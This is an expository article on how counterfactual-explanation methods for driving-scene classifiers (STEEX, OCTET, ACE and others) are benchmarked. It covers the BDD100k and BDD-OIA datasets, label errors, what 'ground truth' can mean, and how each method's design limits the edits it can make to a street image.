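# Benchmarks for counterfactual explanations of driving-scene models

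## Counterfactual explanations and what a benchmark for them contains

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a second image, nearly the same as the first, for which the classifier gives a different output. By comparing the two images, a person can infer what the output depended on. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from driving. A street scene shows a red traffic light and a stopped car ahead with its brake lights on. A classifier that outputs only whether the car carrying the camera may move forward outputs "Stop". STEEX then produces an altered scene with a green traffic light and the brake lights off, for which the classifier outputs "Move Forward".

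The pair of images does not show whether both changes were necessary to switch the classifier's output. Jacob and colleagues therefore ran the search again and allowed only the traffic light to change. Turning the light green was enough to switch the output, although the stopped car still blocked the way. This fault matters in a system meant to drive, and the first altered image did not reveal it.

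Several research groups have built methods that generate such images for driving models. They compare the methods by running them on the same road images and scoring the results automatically. Below, the decision model is the network being explained, the query image is the original picture, and the target decision is the output that the altered picture must produce.

### Definition

The idea of counterfactual explanations comes from the law of automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted an explanation that people could use without understanding the algorithm that had judged them. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 is turned down and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The general form is "the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain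 values, and it would have returned *p′* if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same". Ideally the values change as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues call the result the "closest possible world", a notion they take from philosophy.

Such a statement concerns only the model, so one can make it without knowing what causes what in the world. It may also leave out factors that affected the decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, then the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, if changing a traffic light to green in an image changes the decision model's output, then the light mattered to the decision, but the pedestrian on the kerb may have mattered too.

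For images, Jacob and colleagues require the changes to be both minimal and meaningful. Changes are minimal if the altered image stays as similar as possible to the query image, either because few things change or because some chosen distance between the images is small. If the light turns green, the sky clears and a lorry changes colour all at once, nobody can tell which of these changed the model's output. Changes are meaningful if a person can recognise what changed, such as a lane marking or the position of a car.

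An image can meet one requirement and fail the other. In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2022) cite earlier methods that searched a dataset for a real photograph for which the model gives the opposite output. Such a photograph is easy to understand, but even the closest one in the dataset may differ a lot from the query image.

### The objective

Most methods turn these requirements into an optimisation problem. With $M$ for the decision model, $x^q$ for the query image and $y$ for the target decision, Jacob and colleagues write it in this general form:

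$$\arg\min_{x}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(x),\, y) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(x^q,\, x)$$

The formula selects the image $x$ that minimizes the sum. The decision loss falls as the model gives the target decision a higher probability, and the distance loss grows as $x$ moves away from the query image. At the query image, the distance is zero but the decision loss is high, so the search moves away from that image to reduce the decision loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two losses. The search changes only the input image and keeps the decision model's weights fixed, unlike training, which adjusts the weights to fit the data.

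If $\lambda$, the weight on the distance term, is too high, the image hardly changes and the model's output may never change. Jacob and colleagues tested the other extreme on portraits by setting $\lambda$ to zero. With the distance term, a face-recognition network matched 97.6% of the altered portraits to the original person when the decision model classified smiles, and 96.0% when it classified youth. Without the term, the shares fell to 65.2% and 37.0%, which means the search had reached its target partly by changing who was pictured.

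Wachter and colleagues weight the prediction error instead of the distance. They minimise $\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $f$ is the model, and raise $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. A large $\lambda$ therefore favours reaching the target decision in their formula, but favours staying close to the original image in the later one.

A counterfactual explanation can depend on the distance function used to find it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance-exam score and race, and asked what would have to differ for the prediction to be exactly average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, and the network predicted an above-average result. Under plain squared distance, with race restricted to its two permitted codes, the answer was an exam score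 of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6, which no student can have. When they scaled each variable by its standard deviation, the answer for the same student and network was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. Images have no obviously correct distance either, so if a benchmark scores closeness, its designers have to choose one.

### Adversarial examples and the generator

A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels, the size that the driving papers use, consists of 393,216 numbers. A search that can change all of them can shift each by an amount too small to see, in whichever direction favours the target decision, and the effects on the model's output add up. The decision loss falls sharply while the distance loss barely rises, but a person still sees the same street with the same red light. The result is an adversarial example, an input whose changes are too small or too noise-like for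 a person to notice but still alter the model's output.

An adversarial image is an excellent solution if judged only by the counterfactual objective, as Wachter and colleagues noticed. DeepFool, a well-known attack algorithm, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, which they describe as "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested informally that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. It is therefore at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the actual one. In 2017 they did not think researchers understood the space of natural images well enough to rely on counterfactuals there.

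An adversarial example shows that the decision model is fragile, but it gives an engineer no information about how the model responds to traffic lights or brake lights.

The usual remedy is to take the pixels out of the search's reach. A generator is a network trained to produce images, and in many designs it does so from a comparatively short list of numbers, the latent code. If $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from code $z$, the problem becomes

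$$\arg\min_{z}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(G(z)),\, y) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(z^q,\, z)$$

where $z^q$ is the code that corresponds to the query image. A generator trained on street scenes tends to produce street scenes, so a small step in the code is more likely to recolour a light than to scatter noise. Other designs use the generator as a filter. As *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes it, the method ACE passes the decision model's gradients through a diffusion model, a generator that works by removing noise, in order to steer away from adversarial directions. Neither arrangement guarantees that the change which switched the output is the one a person notices.

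A search through latent codes also needs a starting point, a code whose image resembles the query image. Finding this code is called inversion, and the image generated from it is the reconstruction. Zemni and colleagues estimate the code with an encoder network and then refine it by optimisation. They require the reconstruction to look like the query image and to receive the same output from the decision model, $M(G(z^q)) = M(x^q)$. Without the second condition, the output might already have switched before the search for a counterfactual began, and the later edits would not explain the switch.

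Reconstructions are imperfect. Jacob and colleagues found small differences even in regions where they had set the search to make no changes, and attributed most of these to reconstruction error. DiVE had worked on small face portraits, but when they trained it on driving scenes, all its reconstructions were almost uniformly grey. Comparisons of explanation methods therefore partly measure how well their generators render street scenes.

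Methods differ as well in what they may know about the decision model. To minimise the objective efficiently, a search needs the model's gradients, which give the direction in which each input value should move. A method that uses them has white-box access. A method with black-box access can only submit images and read the outputs. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, work under the black-box restriction. They sort training images by the class that the classifier assigns, teach a text-to-image generator a new "word" for each class, and regenerate the query image with one word swapped for the other. (The "black box" in the title of Wachter and colleagues refers to something else. The person who receives the explanation need not look inside the model, though the authors' own search does use its gradients.)

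### Saliency maps and other uses of the word

The older way of explaining a vision model is the saliency map, which highlights the regions of the query image that influenced the output most but does not show what in those regions mattered. A map that highlights the area around the traffic lights is some use, as Jacob and colleagues remark, but an engineer needs to know that the red colour was decisive. In a less expected case from their own results, green or red gleams on the fronts of buildings switched the output to "Move Forward" or "Stop". A saliency map might have marked the building without showing that the colour of the gleam mattered.

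Counterfactual explanations are also easier to check than saliency maps, since anyone with the decision model can run it on the altered image and see whether the output changes. Zemni and colleagues cite evidence that some saliency maps behave like edge detectors and hardly depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Reading a counterfactual explanation still takes work, because a person has to compare two busy scenes and decide which differences count. In the lecture slides *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) classes counterfactual explanations as faithful to the model but rates their interpretability only "average".

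Other research uses the word "counterfactual" for different tasks. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) test methods that use a causal model to generate images, for instance to show how a patient's scan would look if the patient had a certain disease. Accident analysts ask what would have happened if a driver had braked sooner, which is a question about vehicles rather than a classifier. Some developers make vision-language driving models answer "what if" questions in words before choosing an action. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) found that this shifted most of the models they tested towards stopping or slowing down without changing which parts of the scene those models attended to.

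### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for counterfactual explanations needs a set of query images, a decision model with frozen weights, a target decision for each image, and scores. When the decision model has two outputs, the target is the one it did not give. Each method produces altered images, and a program computes the scores. Jeanneret and colleagues group the scores by what they are meant to measure: whether the altered image reaches the target decision (validity), how little it differs from the query image (sparsity and proximity), and how real it looks (realism).

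A benchmark for ordinary image classification also has an answer key. One would be hard to write for counterfactual explanations, because several different changes may be correct for the same image and model. Jacob and colleagues list some of the changes that could switch a driving decision, such as other traffic light colours, different road markings, better or worse visibility, an added pedestrian, or an obstacle in place of a car. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) still name the lack of ground-truth annotations as a limitation of current methods, including their own.

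Suppose that a decision model responds both to the traffic light and to the gleam on a building. One method returns an image with a green light and another returns one with a green façade, and both images reach the target decision. One image may well score higher because it changed less or looked more natural, but that would not make it a more accurate explanation of the model. Zemni and colleagues complain that the standard benchmarks do not concretely measure whether a person can interpret the explanation. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, researchers in this field have concentrated on evaluating minimality and image quality, and have chosen their measures of image quality ad hoc.

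The driving benchmarks developed as a shared experimental protocol, and nobody released them as a fixed task with reference answers. Jacob and colleagues wanted complex scenes, so they took road images from BDD100k and trained a classifier on BDD-OIA, an extension of BDD100k with labels for permitted actions. Later groups adopted this setup with changes. Zemni and colleagues kept the image source but explained classifiers with four action labels. Guo and colleagues followed the protocol of the ACE paper, reused classifier weights from earlier work and took most of their competitors' results from earlier publications. Their BDD100k table has columns for five scores, three of which are blank for *STEEX*.

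A results table in a driving paper collects numbers that different teams computed over about four years. The rows are comparable only to the extent that those teams used the same images, the same decision model and the same way of counting. *CEL* (2026), a general library and benchmark for counterfactual explanations, instead brings together 18 datasets and 14 methods, some of them reimplemented, under one evaluation protocol. It does this because existing studies often differ in their data splits, models and metrics.

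## Driving images, action labels and the three meanings of ground truth

The road images in these benchmarks come from BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *BDD100K* for ten computer-vision tasks, and they wanted it to vary in place, surroundings and weather. According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), the videos last about 40 seconds each and come from more than 50,000 trips in the United States, including in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Papers on counterfactual explanations use still frames and treat BDD100k as a set of 100,000 images.

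A full frame measures 1280 by 720 pixels, but the decision model receives it at 512 by 256. A traffic light 28 pixels tall in the original shrinks to about 10. Jacob and colleagues point out that details as small as the colour of a traffic light can be crucial for understanding a whole scene.

BDD100k also has segmentation masks for 10,000 of its images. A mask assigns every pixel to a category such as road, car, truck or tree. Jacob and colleagues trained three networks on this subset: one that predicts the mask of a new image, an encoder, and the generator. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), who introduced the ACE method in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, trained their diffusion model on the same 10,000 images. Zemni and colleagues needed no masks and trained their generator on BDD100k's training set. Jacob and colleagues took their query images from the validation set,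 which is held back from training.

The masks show where the cars and the road are, but not what a driver may do there. The benchmarks depend on a second dataset, BDD-OIA, for that information.

### How annotators labelled BDD-OIA

Most driving footage is uneventful. For their BDD-OIA dataset, described in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) wanted scenes in which a driver has to decide something. They selected 22,924 five-second clips from BDD100k, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, in various weather conditions and at various times of day. An average BDD-OIA image contains 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles, compared with 1.2 and 9.7 in BDD100k.

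Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then marked each clip for 21 reasons and four actions (moving forward, stopping or slowing down, going left and going right). Each action gets a yes or a no, so an image's action label is a list of four binary digits. For example, [0, 1, 1, 0] means that the car may stop or go left. "Left" and "right" cover both turns and lane changes. Xu and colleagues had planned separate classes for turns and lane changes, but merged them because BDD100k contained so few opportunities to turn.

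Three of the reasons support moving forward: the light is green, the road is clear, or the car is following traffic. Six support stopping: a traffic light, a traffic sign, or an obstacle, which can be a car, a person, a rider or something else. Each side of the road has six more reasons, of which three allow going that way (the car is in the turning lane, the light allows the turn, or the car in front is turning) and three rule it out (there is no lane, the lane has obstacles in it, or a solid line separates it).

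Xu and colleagues collected the reasons mainly as a training signal. They built a network that predicts actions and reasons together, and varied how much weight the reasons had in training. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a network's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. A perfect network scores 1. The overall F1 for actions was 0.675 with no weight on the reasons and 0.734 with equal weight on actions and reasons. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a different network in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* and found almost no effect, with an F1 of 0.713 without the reasons and between 0.710 and 0.715 with them. The benefit may therefore be specific to the first network.

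The annotators labelled five-second clips, but Xu and colleagues trained and tested on only the final frame of each clip, with 16,082 frames for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing. An annotator watching a clip can see whether the car ahead is braking or pulling away. This may be impossible to tell from a single frame, so some labels may depend on evidence that is not in the image.

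### Possible actions and chosen actions

An action label in BDD-OIA means that the action is possible in the scene, not that the driver took it. Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a second set of labels, derived from motion sensors in the recording cars. Among 11,236 training images with sensor labels, the driver went forward in 6,773, stopped or slowed in 4,258, went left in 111 and went right in 94. A driver who went straight may also have been free to turn, so the sensor labels mostly reflect what the driver intended.

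A network trained on the drivers' choices hardly learned to recognise turns, with an F1 of 0.133 for left and 0.261 for right. The same design trained on labels for possible actions reached 0.522 and 0.594. The two versions had different test labels, so the gap is not a clean measure of quality, but it fits Xu and colleagues' explanation that, with so few examples of turning, a network does best by predicting "forward" or "stop" every time.

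If a label means "possible", Stop and Move Forward can both be true of one image, because a car on a clear road can either keep going or slow down. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) interprets the label [1, 1, 0, 0] this way, as "you can move forward or slow down". Zemni and colleagues also note that the two actions are "not mutually exclusive".

The annotators may seldom have marked both Move Forward and Stop on the same image. Xu and colleagues count 12,491 images with Move Forward and 10,432 with Stop, which makes 22,923 labels for 22,924 images, so there is exactly one fewer image with both labels than with neither. A car that can neither go nor stop makes little sense, so an image with neither label probably has a blank annotation. If blank annotations are rare, nearly every image has exactly one of the two labels, and the annotators treated Stop and Move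 Forward as opposites. Nearly every image with more than one label would then include a turn. The four actions have 35,366 positive labels in total, or about 1.5 per image.

### Errors in the labels

Some of the labels are wrong. Hosseini Azad and colleagues show two test images in which they judge the annotators to be mistaken. In one, the label permits a right turn, although snow, a pavement and a person leave no lane on that side. In the other, the labelled action and reason are both wrong. Their own network gave what they consider the correct answers for both. They left such cases out of the F1 calculation and add that their scores would otherwise have been "significantly higher". Two images are not enough to support that claim, and the researchers do not estimate how common such errors are.

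A larger problem appears in *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024), which removed duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations before training. This left 7,946 images for training, 1,118 for validation and 2,236 for testing, a total of 11,300, or about half of the original dataset. The paper does not report how many of the removed images lacked annotations and how many were duplicates. If thousands lacked annotations, then by the arithmetic above a similar number of images must be marked for both Stop and Move Forward.

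Even the published counts of the reasons conflict. Xu and colleagues and Hosseini Azad and colleagues print the same 21 numbers in the same order, but no number is matched to the same reason in both papers. In the original paper, riders are the obstacle in 5,255 images and cars in only 233. In the later paper, cars are the obstacle in 5,381 images and riders in 233. The later version is much more plausible, because Xu and colleagues selected clips with more than five vehicles. The mistake is probably in the printed table rather than in the labels, but anyone weighting the reasons by frequency would need to check the data files first.

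These errors matter less for counterfactual explanations than for an ordinary classification benchmark, because the human labels are used only to train the decision model.

### The shared classifier

Jacob and colleagues trained that decision model on BDD-OIA, and others have since reused it. It takes a 512 by 256 image and outputs either Move Forward or Stop/Slow down. Later papers identify it as a DenseNet121, a standard 121-layer image-classification network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones. Jeanneret and colleagues used the trained weights from Jacob and colleagues in the ACE experiments to make the comparison fair, and they followed the same two-answer design in their work on text-to-image models. Zemni and colleagues also describe their network as a DenseNet121, but theirs gives a separate yes or no for each of the four actions.

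If two methods explain the same frozen classifier, a difference between their results cannot come from the network. Results for "Stop" cannot be compared in this way between the two-answer classifier and the four-answer one, because "Stop" means something different in each. The two-answer classifier has learned only whether the car can move forward, and "Stop" is the name for a "no". In the four-answer classifier, Stop is a separate output, so an altered image can change it from "no" to "yes" while Move Forward stays at "yes".

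Jacob and colleagues do not give the classifier's accuracy, and neither do the later papers when they describe their setup. The scores of other networks on BDD-OIA offer some indication of it. Xu and colleagues compared a plain ResNet-101, which processes the whole image at once, with their own network, which detects objects and combines them with the rest of the scene.

| Action | Images marked possible | F1, network of Xu and colleagues | F1, ResNet-101 |
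|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 12,491 | 0.829 | 0.755 |
| Stop or slow down | 10,432 | 0.781 | 0.607 |
| Left turn or lane change | 5,902 | 0.630 | 0.098 |
| Right turn or lane change | 6,541 | 0.634 | 0.108 |

DenseNet121 is more like the plain network, although Xu and colleagues ran theirs on smaller images of 224 × 224 pixels. None of the nine networks that Hosseini Azad and colleagues compare has an overall F1 for actions above 0.734, which Xu and colleagues had already reached in 2020. The shared classifier is therefore probably wrong about a fair number of scenes, and its left and right outputs are especially suspect.

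A weak classifier is still worth explaining, because one purpose of an explanation is to find faults. But when the classifier's accuracy is unreported, readers cannot easily interpret an altered image that switches the output for an absurd reason. The classifier may be poor, or the explanation method may have found an oddity in a good one.

The query images add to the difficulty because the classifier was trained on crowded scenes, while an average BDD100k image has far fewer pedestrians. Most BDD100k images also have no BDD-OIA label, so the classifier's accuracy on them can't be measured. Jeanneret and colleagues also ran ACE on the BDD-OIA validation images, which do have labels, but they did not use the labels to measure success.

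### Three things that "ground truth" can mean

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the answer a person has recorded for an image. For a counterfactual explanation, the term could refer to any of three things: the human label, which is the annotators' judgement that an action is possible; the decision model's output, whether or not the annotators would agree with it; or the image features on which that output depends.

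Suppose a car is waiting behind another at a red light. The annotators mark Stop and give the traffic light as the reason. The classifier also outputs Stop, but it responds only to the brake lights of the car ahead. Its output matches the human label, but the cause of that output differs from the annotators' reason. For this classifier, an altered image with the brake lights off is a correct explanation. Turning only the traffic light green would match the annotators' reason but would not change the output.

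The 21 reasons in BDD-OIA do not supply the answer key that counterfactual explanations lack. They are people's reasons, and a network can reach the right action in some other way. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses BDD-OIA to study this problem, linking the reasons to the actions by logical rules. For instance, the car may turn left if at least one enabling condition holds and no blocking condition does. A network that confuses one enabling condition with another can still choose the correct action, so such errors are hard to notice from the actions alone.

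Having a network predict its reasons does not show why it chose an action. Hosseini Azad and colleagues propose a joint F1 score that gives credit only when the predicted action and the predicted reason are both correct. Their network scores 0.487, and they conclude that it made "the correct decision for the correct reason" in 48.73% of cases. But the predicted reason is just another output that they compare with a human label, and the action may depend on something else. In their design, the predicted actions feed into the part of the network that produces the reasons, so information flows from the decision to its justification.

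Under the standard protocol for counterfactual explanations, a program gives the altered image to the decision model and checks whether the output equals the target decision. Researchers then report the share of images that pass, often called the flip rate. The protocol doesn't use the human labels, and no annotator looks at the altered image to say which actions it permits. It doesn't use the model's reasons either. Zemni and colleagues observe that researchers usually have no access to a model's inner workings, so they cannot compare what people learn from an explanation with a known truth.

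For any query image, many altered images can pass this check. With $M$ for the decision model and $y$ for the target decision, they form the set

$$V = \{\,x : M(x) = y\,\}$$

and the check accepts every member of it. Zemni and colleagues give an example with a single street scene that their classifier considers open to the left. Their unrestricted search moved the cars parked on the left closer. When they allowed only a yellow car to change, the search shifted that car to the left. When they allowed only the road to change, a double line appeared on it. All three images switched the output to "cannot go left", and all three are sensible answers. Nothing in the data identifies one of them as the correct one.

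In principle, if every method used the same distance and could search all of $V$, the counterfactual explanation should be the member of $V$ closest to the query image, which is usually unique. But each driving method measures distance at least partly in its own way, and can produce only the images that its generator and search allow. The method of Jacob and colleagues, for example, keeps every object in its original place, so it cannot produce an image with a displaced yellow car, however close that image is to the query.

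### Gleams on building façades

Jacob and colleagues provide the clearest test of these distinctions. They searched for changes to the buildings alone and found that green or red gleams on façades can switch the classifier's output. They took this as a sign that the classifier might need further investigation before safe deployment.

Such an image is wrong by human labels. The traffic lights and cars are unchanged, so an annotator would presumably mark the same actions as before, though nobody seems to have tested this. The image is a complete success by the model's output, and it may also be correct about the reasons for that output. The classifier learned from whole images labelled yes or no, with no indication of which object the green had to belong to, so it could have learned to respond to bright patches of green or red wherever they appear. In that case the explanation is true of the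 model and shows that the model uses the wrong cues for driving.

A benchmark that scored explanations by their agreement with the annotators' reasons would reward an image in which the traffic light turns green. It would give no credit for the gleam on the façade, because none of the 21 reasons mentions buildings, even though the gleam is the more useful discovery for an engineer.

However, the images do not prove that the gleams alone switched the output. The search altered the code that controls the buildings' appearance, and Jacob and colleagues hand-drew ellipses around the changes they considered significant. Other changes to the façades may have contributed. Reconstruction errors also made the rest of the scene differ slightly from the photograph. A stricter test would be to paste only the gleam into the original photograph, rerun the classifier, and repeat this for many scenes. Jacob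 and colleagues present individual examples, so it is not known how often a gleam would be enough.

If the original photograph contained no gleam, the classifier cannot have been responding to one. Such a pair of images can show at most that the output would have been different if a gleam had been present. Zemni and colleagues interpret their own results this way. When a search adds a double line to the road, they infer that the absence of such a line influenced the original decision.

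### The case for and against checking only the output

It makes sense to rely on the model's output because the explanation is about the decision model's behaviour. The check is also exact and repeatable, unlike annotators' answers. Researchers can use the BDD100k images only because the check needs no labels. Wrong labels do not corrupt it either. If annotators wrongly labelled a right turn into a snowy pavement as allowed, the classifier may have learned something false about right turns, and a faithful explanation should show that.

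The objection is that the check accepts too many images. In *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent unless one adds semantics, by which they mean representations that mean something to a person. The model's output supplies no semantics, so an image with invisible noise passes the check as well as one with a green traffic light.

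At the opposite extreme, an image can pass after a change so large that it explains little. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied their text-to-image method to BDD100k, it modified most parts of the image but still reached the target decision 81.8% of the time. They attribute the difficulty to the task, since several things in a scene may together determine whether a car should stop, and they still consider the images somewhat useful for debugging.

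Researchers therefore add scores for closeness and realism, which penalise large changes and implausible images. These scores narrow the set of acceptable images but provide no information about why the model produced its output.

The check on the output seems necessary but weak. An image that fails it is not a counterfactual explanation, but passing shows only that the classifier's output differs between two images. Whoever compares the images still has to infer what the classifier relies on.

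### Synthetic pairs with a known answer

Medical imaging researchers face a related problem and have tried to create the missing ground truth artificially. Given a brain scan, a generator should show how the same brain would look if one thing were different. Melistas and colleagues, who compare such generators, name the lack of observable ground truth as a central difficulty, since no one can scan a patient in a condition the patient does not have.

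Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, avoided the difficulty by using simulated patients. They deformed a template brain to create 2,002 artificial subjects, each in two versions that are identical except for a small deformation in one region, the right postcentral gyrus. The generator receives the version without that small deformation and has to add it. The other version provides the correct answer for every pixel.

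Let $z$ be the correct change, that is, the difference between the two versions, and let $\tilde z$ be the change that the generator made. Stanley and colleagues calculate

$$E = \frac{\tilde z \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert^2}, \qquad A = \sqrt{\lVert \tilde z \rVert^2 - (E\,\lVert z \rVert)^2}$$

The first quantity, effectiveness, measures how much of the intended change the generator made. It equals 1 if the generator added the full deformation and 0.5 if it added half. The second, amplification, measures everything else that changed and is ideally 0.

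They tested two generators, MACAW and HVAE, and also evaluated them in the usual way, with a separate classifier trained to detect the deformation. The classifier detected it in 98.0% of MACAW's images and 83.9% of HVAE's, so MACAW appeared to be better. Comparison with the known answers suggested the opposite. HVAE's effectiveness was mostly close to 1, while MACAW's varied widely, and MACAW made more unwanted changes. In one scan they show in detail, MACAW had added the deformation but also altered tissue throughout the brain. The classifier detected the deformation in such images with high confidence, but missed it in some of HVAE's images where it was almost perfect.

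This result does not apply directly to driving. The brain study uses a classifier to judge whether the deformation is present, and that judgment can be wrong. The driving benchmarks study the classifier itself, so its output is the behavior to be explained and cannot be wrong in the same sense. The brain study also fixes in advance which change is wanted, whereas a counterfactual explanation is meant to find out which change matters. The result is still a warning that a classifier can readily accept an image even when much of what changed in it was irrelevant.

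An equivalent answer key for driving would have to describe the decision model itself. Researchers can approximate one by training a known flaw into the model, or by changing one element of a simulated scene and running the model again.

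## How the compared methods alter a driving image

A method can return only images that its generator can produce and its search can find, so its design limits what an engineer can learn from it. The design also affects the scores, because some methods regenerate the whole scene while others copy most of it from the original photograph.

Published comparisons on driving scenes focus on six methods. STEEX and OCTET convert the image into a short description of the scene, edit the description and generate a new image from it. DiME, ACE and MaskDiME edit the image itself with a diffusion model, guided by the decision model's gradients. TIME also uses a diffusion model, but guides it with learned words.

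| Method | What it can change | What it cannot change | Access to the decision model | Training images of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX (2022) | Appearance of each class of object | Position, shape and number of objects | Gradients | 10,000 BDD100k images with masks |
| OCTET (2023) | Appearance, position, size and presence of objects | Details that its 40 blobs do not capture | Gradients | BDD100k training set, no masks |
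| DiME (2022) | Any part of the image | Overall layout, for the most part | Gradients | Probably the same 10,000 images as ACE |
| ACE (2023) | Regions inside a mask | Anything outside the mask | Gradients | 10,000 BDD100k images |
| TIME (2023) | Any part of the image | Nothing ruled out | Outputs only | A large general image collection |
| MaskDiME (2026) | Pixels with the largest gradients | Pixels outside the final mask | Gradients | Reuses an earlier diffusion model |

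### Repainting a fixed layout

STEEX begins with a segmentation network, which predicts a mask of 20 classes for the query image. This map of the scene stays the same throughout. An encoder condenses the appearance of each class into a list of numbers, its style vector, and the generator paints the scene from the map and the style vectors. The search for a counterfactual adjusts only the style vectors. Jacob and colleagues ran it for 100 steps and measured distance by the squared change in each vector, summed over the classes:

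$$L_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{c} \lVert z_c - z_c^q \rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_c$ is the style vector of class $c$, and $z_c^q$ is its value for the query image.

STEEX can turn a red light green or switch off brake lights, but it cannot move a car or add a pedestrian because it keeps the scene's layout fixed. Jacob and colleagues fixed the layout to spare users a choice among too many possible explanations. Zemni and colleagues object that STEEX therefore gives no information about whether an object's position matters.

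STEEX uses one style vector for all the cars in a scene, so to switch off the brake lights of the car ahead, the search has to alter the vector that also controls the parked cars. Zemni and colleagues observed that STEEX tends to restyle a whole class even when only one member affects the decision model's output. They think this is why its images are further from the query image than those of their own method.

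STEEX also depends on its segmentation network. When Jacob and colleagues replaced the predicted maps with hand-made ones, the scores barely changed, but they ran this check on face portraits, where the regions are large. The network is more likely to miss a traffic light ten pixels tall, and if it labels those pixels as building or sky, the generator has no traffic-light region to turn green.

Because each class has its own vector, a user can restrict the search to chosen classes and hold the others at their original values. Jacob and colleagues call the result a region-targeted counterfactual explanation. They used it to show that the traffic light alone could switch the output in their opening example, and to find the gleams on façades. If the search succeeds, changing the chosen class is enough to switch the output, given the small errors in the reconstruction. A failed search is harder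 to interpret because the class may be irrelevant to the decision, the search may have stopped too early, or the change that matters may be a displacement, which STEEX cannot make.

### Objects that can move

OCTET describes the scene as 40 "blobs". Each blob is an ellipse with five numbers for its position and shape (two coordinates, a scale, an aspect ratio and an angle) and a style vector for its appearance. The generator draws the ellipses on a canvas and turns the canvas into a street scene. It leaves out any blob whose scale is zero or negative, so the search can remove or add an object by moving a blob's scale across zero.

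Zemni and colleagues adapted this generator from BlobGAN, a network for indoor scenes, and trained it for 17 days without labels for what the objects were or where they were. To find out what each blob represented, they removed blobs one at a time from generated scenes and used a segmentation network to count the car pixels that disappeared. Six of the 40 blobs very probably represent cars. Judging by where their centres usually lie, blob 30 is a car in the middle of the image and blob 35 is a car on the right.

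To explain a real photograph, OCTET first finds blobs that reproduce it, a step called inversion. Inversion penalises both visible differences between the reconstruction and the photograph and differences in the features that the decision model computes from them, so that the reconstruction keeps whatever the decision depended on. Inversion takes 85% of the roughly 28 seconds that OCTET spends on an image.

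Only then does the search for the target decision begin. Its distance term adds up the absolute changes in every blob, with $\phi_k$ for the spatial numbers of blob $k$ and $\psi_k$ for its style:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{k=1}^{40} \lVert \phi_k - \phi_k^q \rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_k - \psi_k^q \rVert_1$$

The choice between absolute and squared distance affects which explanation the search finds. Suppose the search could reach the target decision either by changing one number by 1 or by changing ten numbers by 0.1 each. The squared distance in STEEX is 1 for the single change and 0.1 for the ten small ones, so it favours many slight changes. The absolute distance in OCTET is 1 for both, so it does not favour spreading the change out. The search therefore more often leaves most blobs unchanged, and a person has fewer differences to interpret.

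OCTET's images often differ from the original photograph in many small ways. Zemni and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reconstruction. They found the changes sparse enough when they started from generated scenes, which need no reconstruction. They decided against an extra penalty on changed pixels because it would have been large for any explanation that moves an object.

OCTET also allows object-targeted explanations, in which the user selects particular blobs and chooses whether the search can alter their position, style or both. This is finer than the region-targeted search in STEEX, which treats all the cars as one region.

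### A braking car, explained twice

One scene in the OCTET paper shows how much the choice of method matters. A car ahead appears to have its brake lights on, but the decision model does not output "Stop". The target decision is therefore "Stop", and the engineer wants to know what was missing from the image that would have led the model to output it.

Zemni and colleagues show no STEEX result for this scene, but the method's design determines what one could look like. The segmentation network marks the outline of the car ahead, and the encoder computes one style vector for all cars in view. A search restricted to cars can make the lamps of the car ahead a stronger red, and may do the same to the other cars. The outline doesn't change, so the car stays at the same distance. If brighter lamps switch the output, the engineer concludes that the original ones were too faint. If moving the car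 nearer is the only change to it that would switch the output, the restricted search fails, and an unrestricted search has to change something else, perhaps the traffic light or the road surface.

Zemni and colleagues used OCTET to target the blob of the car in front. In the resulting image, the car is closer and its brake lights stand out more, and the decision model outputs "Stop". They then targeted other car blobs, including inactive ones that corresponded to nothing in the photograph. The search added a second vehicle, which STEEX could not have done. This vehicle had its brake lights on, and the output again became "Stop". Zemni and colleagues had not expected this result and suggest that the decision model may need further investigation.

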